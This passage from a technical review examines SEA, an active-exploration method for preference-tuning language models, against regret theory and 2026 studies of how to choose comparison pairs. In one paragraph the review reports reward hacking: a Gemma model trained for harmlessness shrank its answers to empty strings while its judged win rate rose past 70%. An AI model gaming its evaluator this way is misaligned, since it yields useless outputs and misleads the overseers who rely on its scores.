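Liu and colleagues ranked a purely information-seeking rule above double Thompson sampling, which is essentially SEA's live-user rule. This ranking also conflicts with earlier results from Dwaracherla and colleagues, who measured the quality of the final system too. They found that the information-seeking rule did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling.

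Several differences between the studies could account for this. Dwaracherla's team used a noisy judge and a fixed policy, so the judge's answers trained only the reward model. In SEA, the judge's answers also train the policy, which may benefit from comparisons between a good response and a clearly worse one. The two information-seeking rules also differ. The earlier rule measured uncertainty as disagreement about the probability that one response would win. The later rule measured it as disagreement about the difference in scores, so it can register a large disagreement even when every head gives the same response a near-certain chance of winning.

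SEA's paid-annotator rule differs from the pure-uncertainty rule in two ways. It includes one response that may be the best, and it measures uncertainty better by using win probabilities. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first difference explains its better result, but the second may also contribute.

### A language model as judge

Because real people are less predictable than Skywork, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. In each query, they asked it which of two summaries was better. Judging pairs directly also allows circular preferences, which Skywork's scores rule out.

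The results were more variable, and the two earlier active methods swapped places. APL learned quickly at first, but passive online DPO eventually overtook it. XPO was unstable early in training but finished ahead of passive online DPO. SEA learned fastest and reached the highest win rate.

With the 1B model, APL did better than XPO when Skywork was the judge but worse when GPT-4o-mini was, so the ranking of active methods can depend heavily on the judge. SEA led under both, which is evidence that its lead does not depend on some peculiarity of Skywork. But the GPT-4o-mini test covers only the 1B model and the same summarising task, and GPT-4o-mini is still a stand-in for people.

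It is also unclear how consistently the second judge, GPT-4o-mini, labeled pairs. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (APL) tested two candidate judges by having each label the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave consistent answers more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 only about 60%. Liu and colleagues give no such figure for GPT-4o-mini, so the higher variance could reflect inconsistent answers or the small number of runs.

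## Do theory and later experiments support the claim?

Liu and colleagues don't prove a regret bound for SEA. They build on methods that have such bounds, but the proofs of those bounds rely on assumptions that SEA doesn't meet. The evidence for SEA's efficiency therefore has to come from experiments, and results published in 2026 differ on how much active exploration helps.

### What the proofs assume

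A regret bound limits how fast total regret can grow over T rounds. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner never stops making suboptimal choices. If it grows in proportion to √T, the average regret per round halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

SEA uses double Thompson sampling with live users. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) proves a bound of order K² log T for this method, assuming K fixed actions, no contexts and no exact ties. Wu and Liu's algorithm counts how often each action beats each of the others. In SEA, nearly every round brings a new prompt and new responses, so these counts would stay close to zero.

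Wu and Liu's learner can also compare the best action with itself, while SEA's live-user rule always shows two different responses. Suppose the best response has a reward of 2 and the next best 1.8. Even a learner that knew these rewards would add at least 0.1 to its regret every round, so its total regret would grow in proportion to T.

Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, allow prompts to change and place no limit on the number of possible responses. If the reward is a linear function of d known features, they prove a regret bound of order d√T, ignoring logarithms, which no algorithm can improve on in the worst case. Their method adds a "Feel-Good" term that makes the learner more likely to draw reward functions that predict high rewards. The proof also requires the learner to choose the two responses independently. SEA has no such term,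 and its paid-annotator rule chooses the second response by comparing it with the first. The method worked well in simulations without the extra term, but Li and colleagues left further study of that version to future work.

Liu and colleagues justify their ensemble partly by citing *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (Qin, Wen and colleagues, 2022). That analysis covers linear rewards with Gaussian noise and a finite set of K actions, and the learner sees numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Matching the bound for exact Thompson sampling takes an ensemble of about KT/d models, where T is the number of rounds and d is the number of features. With 20 actions, 50,000 rounds and 1,000 features, that is 1,000 models, while SEA uses 20.

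More recent proofs need far fewer models. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that a number proportional to d log T is enough, and that with d/2 models or fewer, regret grows in proportion to T on some problems. An ensemble of 20 therefore has no general guarantee in a linear problem with 40 or more features. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) reduces the requirement to order d log d + d log log T by redrawing the models' random perturbations whenever the data have changed substantially.

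In all three analyses, each model trains on its own copy of the rewards with random noise added, whereas SEA's heads start from different weights but train on the same answers. Suppose a learner estimates a single number, with an initial uncertainty of 1 and observation errors with a standard deviation of 1. After 99 observations, its uncertainty should be 0.1. Linear models with different starting points but identical data would differ by only about 0.01, so the learner would be far too confident. SEA's penalty works differently, so these figures don't carry over, but nothing ensures that the heads' disagreement matches the correct uncertainty. This problem may not have shown up in SEA's main experiments because Skywork's answers contain no noise.

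Proving a regret bound for SEA's live-user rule would not settle whether its main claim is true. Such bounds apply to regret during learning, whereas SEA focuses on the quality of the final policy. They also describe how regret grows, so they are little help in estimating how many queries a method saves compared with passive training.

### A larger test of active exploration

Three studies from 2026 test ideas behind SEA on newer models, but none reruns SEA itself. The most favourable comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Their 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and many other subjects, while SEA's experiments covered only Reddit summaries. The simulated judge was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It picked between responses at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities.

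For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses. An ensemble of 100 reward heads estimated the chance that each response would beat each other response, and the learner had a judge compare the pair on which those estimates varied most. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the lowest was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and a judge's choice between those two would give the learner almost no information.

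This rule is close to the pure-uncertainty strategy that came second in SEA's comparison for paid annotators, but uses win probabilities instead of score differences. Asghari and colleagues did not test the SEA rule that came first.

Asghari and colleagues trained their policy with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The training signal for each response was the estimated probability that it would beat the other response in its pair, minus one half, plus a small positive constant they call an affirmative nudge. If the estimate was 0.7, the signals before adding the constant were 0.2 for that response and −0.2 for the other. Without the constant, performance collapsed after a certain amount of training.

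With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. That tenfold saving comes from several changes at once, including online updates, the nudge and active choice. The fair comparison for active choice is Asghari and colleagues' own online RLHF, which used the same nudge and also generated 16 responses, but picked the two to compare at random. Active choice did better, but they report this only as curves, without a figure for the saving. The tenfold saving is relative to offline RLHF, so it isn't comparable with SEA's two-to-five-fold saving, which is relative to passive online training.

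Asghari and colleagues also extrapolate to a projected 1,000-fold saving, with a million choices under active exploration matching a billion in offline training. They fitted a curve to each method in which the gap to a 100% win rate shrinks as a power of the number of choices. A billion choices is 5,000 times more than their experiments used. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at a million, the exponent for active exploration must be about 2.2 times that for offline training, and both curves must keep their shape far beyond the data.

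Their results without a reward model are more relevant to SEA. Training the policy directly on the choices worked better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online method. In that method, the policy trained on about three pairs labeled only by the reward model for every pair sent to the judge. SEA uses about three such pairs for every seven sent to the judge. If a reward model helps this much even when the learner queries random pairs, the labels from SEA's ensemble may account for a good part of its advantage.

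### Why two good responses can make a poor comparison

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, researchers compared nine methods of choosing pairs of answers. Thirty open-weight models each answered every prompt, and most of the methods used an ensemble like SEA's to pick two of the answers. A judge model rated the two for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions, and the one with the higher average was marked as preferred. The researchers then used each method's dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

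The table shows the gains from seven of the rules. The language model started with an average of 0.506 on four benchmarks, and the reward model started at 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The researchers treated differences of less than 0.008 on the benchmarks, or 0.02 for the reward model, as too small to be meaningful.

| How the pair is chosen | Gain for the language model | Gain for the reward model |
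|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Infomax: greatest uncertainty | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| MaxMinLCB: cautious estimates of which response wins | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling: large predicted gap | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB: largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen: a large model against a small one | 0.137 | 0.100 |

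Double Thompson sampling improved the language model half as much as random choice did, and it was also worse than random choice for the reward model. It found good responses, but it often compared two strong ones, and the language model learned little from the difference. Liu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the weak final policy that SEA's live-user rule produced.

The new rules choose contrasting responses to compare. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws two reward functions and picks the highest-scoring response under one and the lowest-scoring response under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the highest plausible quality of one response and the lowest plausible quality of the other. With either rule, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better language model than 60,000 comparisons chosen at random or by the standard bandit rules.

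The study did not include SEA's paid-annotator rule, which pairs a response that may be the best with one for which the ensemble's predictions vary widely. The second response may be much weaker, so this rule should produce more contrast than double Thompson sampling. But it does not select for contrast directly and might do worse than the new rules.

DeltaQwen uses no preference queries. It pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes the larger model's answer is better. This produced the best language-model average with DPO, which is awkward for any method that aims to save preference queries. However, it also produced by far the worst reward model in the table, and its language-model results fell sharply with two other direct optimisers, IPO and SimPO.

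Like the size of SEA's lead, the other rankings changed with the optimiser. Random choice and double Thompson sampling did much better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO, but only on large datasets. The two large-gap rules stayed among the best throughout.

### Random pairs as a strong baseline

Oh et al. compared APL with choosing pairs at random on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models to be harmless, be helpful or follow general instructions, using judges that ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. Both methods had the same labelling budget in each comparison.

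Across their 27 combinations of task, judge and model, random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 and APL in 10, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. When GPT-5 judged the 7-billion-parameter model, random pairs achieved a win rate of 54.7% against the starting model, while APL achieved 49.0%, which is no improvement. APL also took 181 seconds for each cycle of querying and updating, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs, because it had to generate and score a pool of candidates.

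Win rates, the only thing SEA's experiments measured, also proved an unreliable measure of progress. In one example, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to satisfy a judge of harmlessness by writing shorter responses. They averaged 206 characters at the start and were all empty after 500 steps, yet the model's win rate had passed 70%.

APL sometimes prevented such failures, but it is not a dependable safeguard. When the same Gemma model trained for harmlessness with that judge, its average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points with random pairs and barely changed with APL. But when a Llama model trained on general instructions with a weak judge, its accuracy rose by 1.1 points with random pairs and fell by 9.4 with APL.

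These results count against APL more than against SEA. APL first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, meaning they vary the most. A request for a poem can produce high entropy because many poems would do, which is different from the epistemic uncertainty that SEA's ensemble is meant to measure. Oh and colleagues also mainly compared the models at the end of training, so their results would not show whether APL had learned faster early on and then levelled off at the same win rate.

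*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, ICLR 2026) offers another way to measure uncertainty without a separate reward model. It uses the policy's gradients, which describe how the policy's parameters affect its implied rewards.

### Where the studies conflict

Asghari and colleagues gained from querying the most uncertain pairs, but in *ActiveUltraFeedback* such pairs were worse than random ones for training a language model. The most likely explanation is that the two studies used the pairs differently. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the language model trained only on the pairs the rule selected. Asghari and colleagues used the uncertain pairs to improve a reward model, then also trained the policy on the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest. Those responses gave the policy the contrast that the uncertain pairs may have lacked. The table fits this explanation, since infomax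 matched random choice for the reward model and fell behind only for the language model. SEA uses each queried pair to train both the reward model and the policy, so its rule has to balance the needs of both.

Large gaps helped in *ActiveUltraFeedback* but not in the experiments of Oh and colleagues, although APL also favours pairs with a large gap in implied reward. One difference is that *ActiveUltraFeedback* draws responses from thirty models of varying quality, which provide much more contrast than repeated samples from one model. SEA samples from a single policy, so it may have less to gain from seeking large gaps.

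The other difference is what predicts the gap. APL uses the rewards implied by the policy it is training. If the policy already scores one response far above the other and the judge agrees, DPO gives the pair little weight, so the policy learns much from such a pair only when the judge disagrees. SEA and *ActiveUltraFeedback* both use a separate ensemble, which can predict a large gap that the policy has not yet learned.

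Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models start out so capable that they learn enough from random pairs. This would fit SEA's experiments, where APL's advantage faded as the models grew. But Asghari and colleagues found a benefit from active choice with a 9-billion-parameter model, larger than any that Oh and colleagues tested, so a capable starting model does not by itself make active choice useless. Asghari and colleagues also used a separate reward model and a wider range of prompts, and either could have left more for active choice to improve.

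How the pairs are used may also explain why double Thompson sampling worked best of the methods Dwaracherla and colleagues tested. Their reward model had to rank good responses accurately, and comparing two strong candidates is a sensible way to train it to do so.
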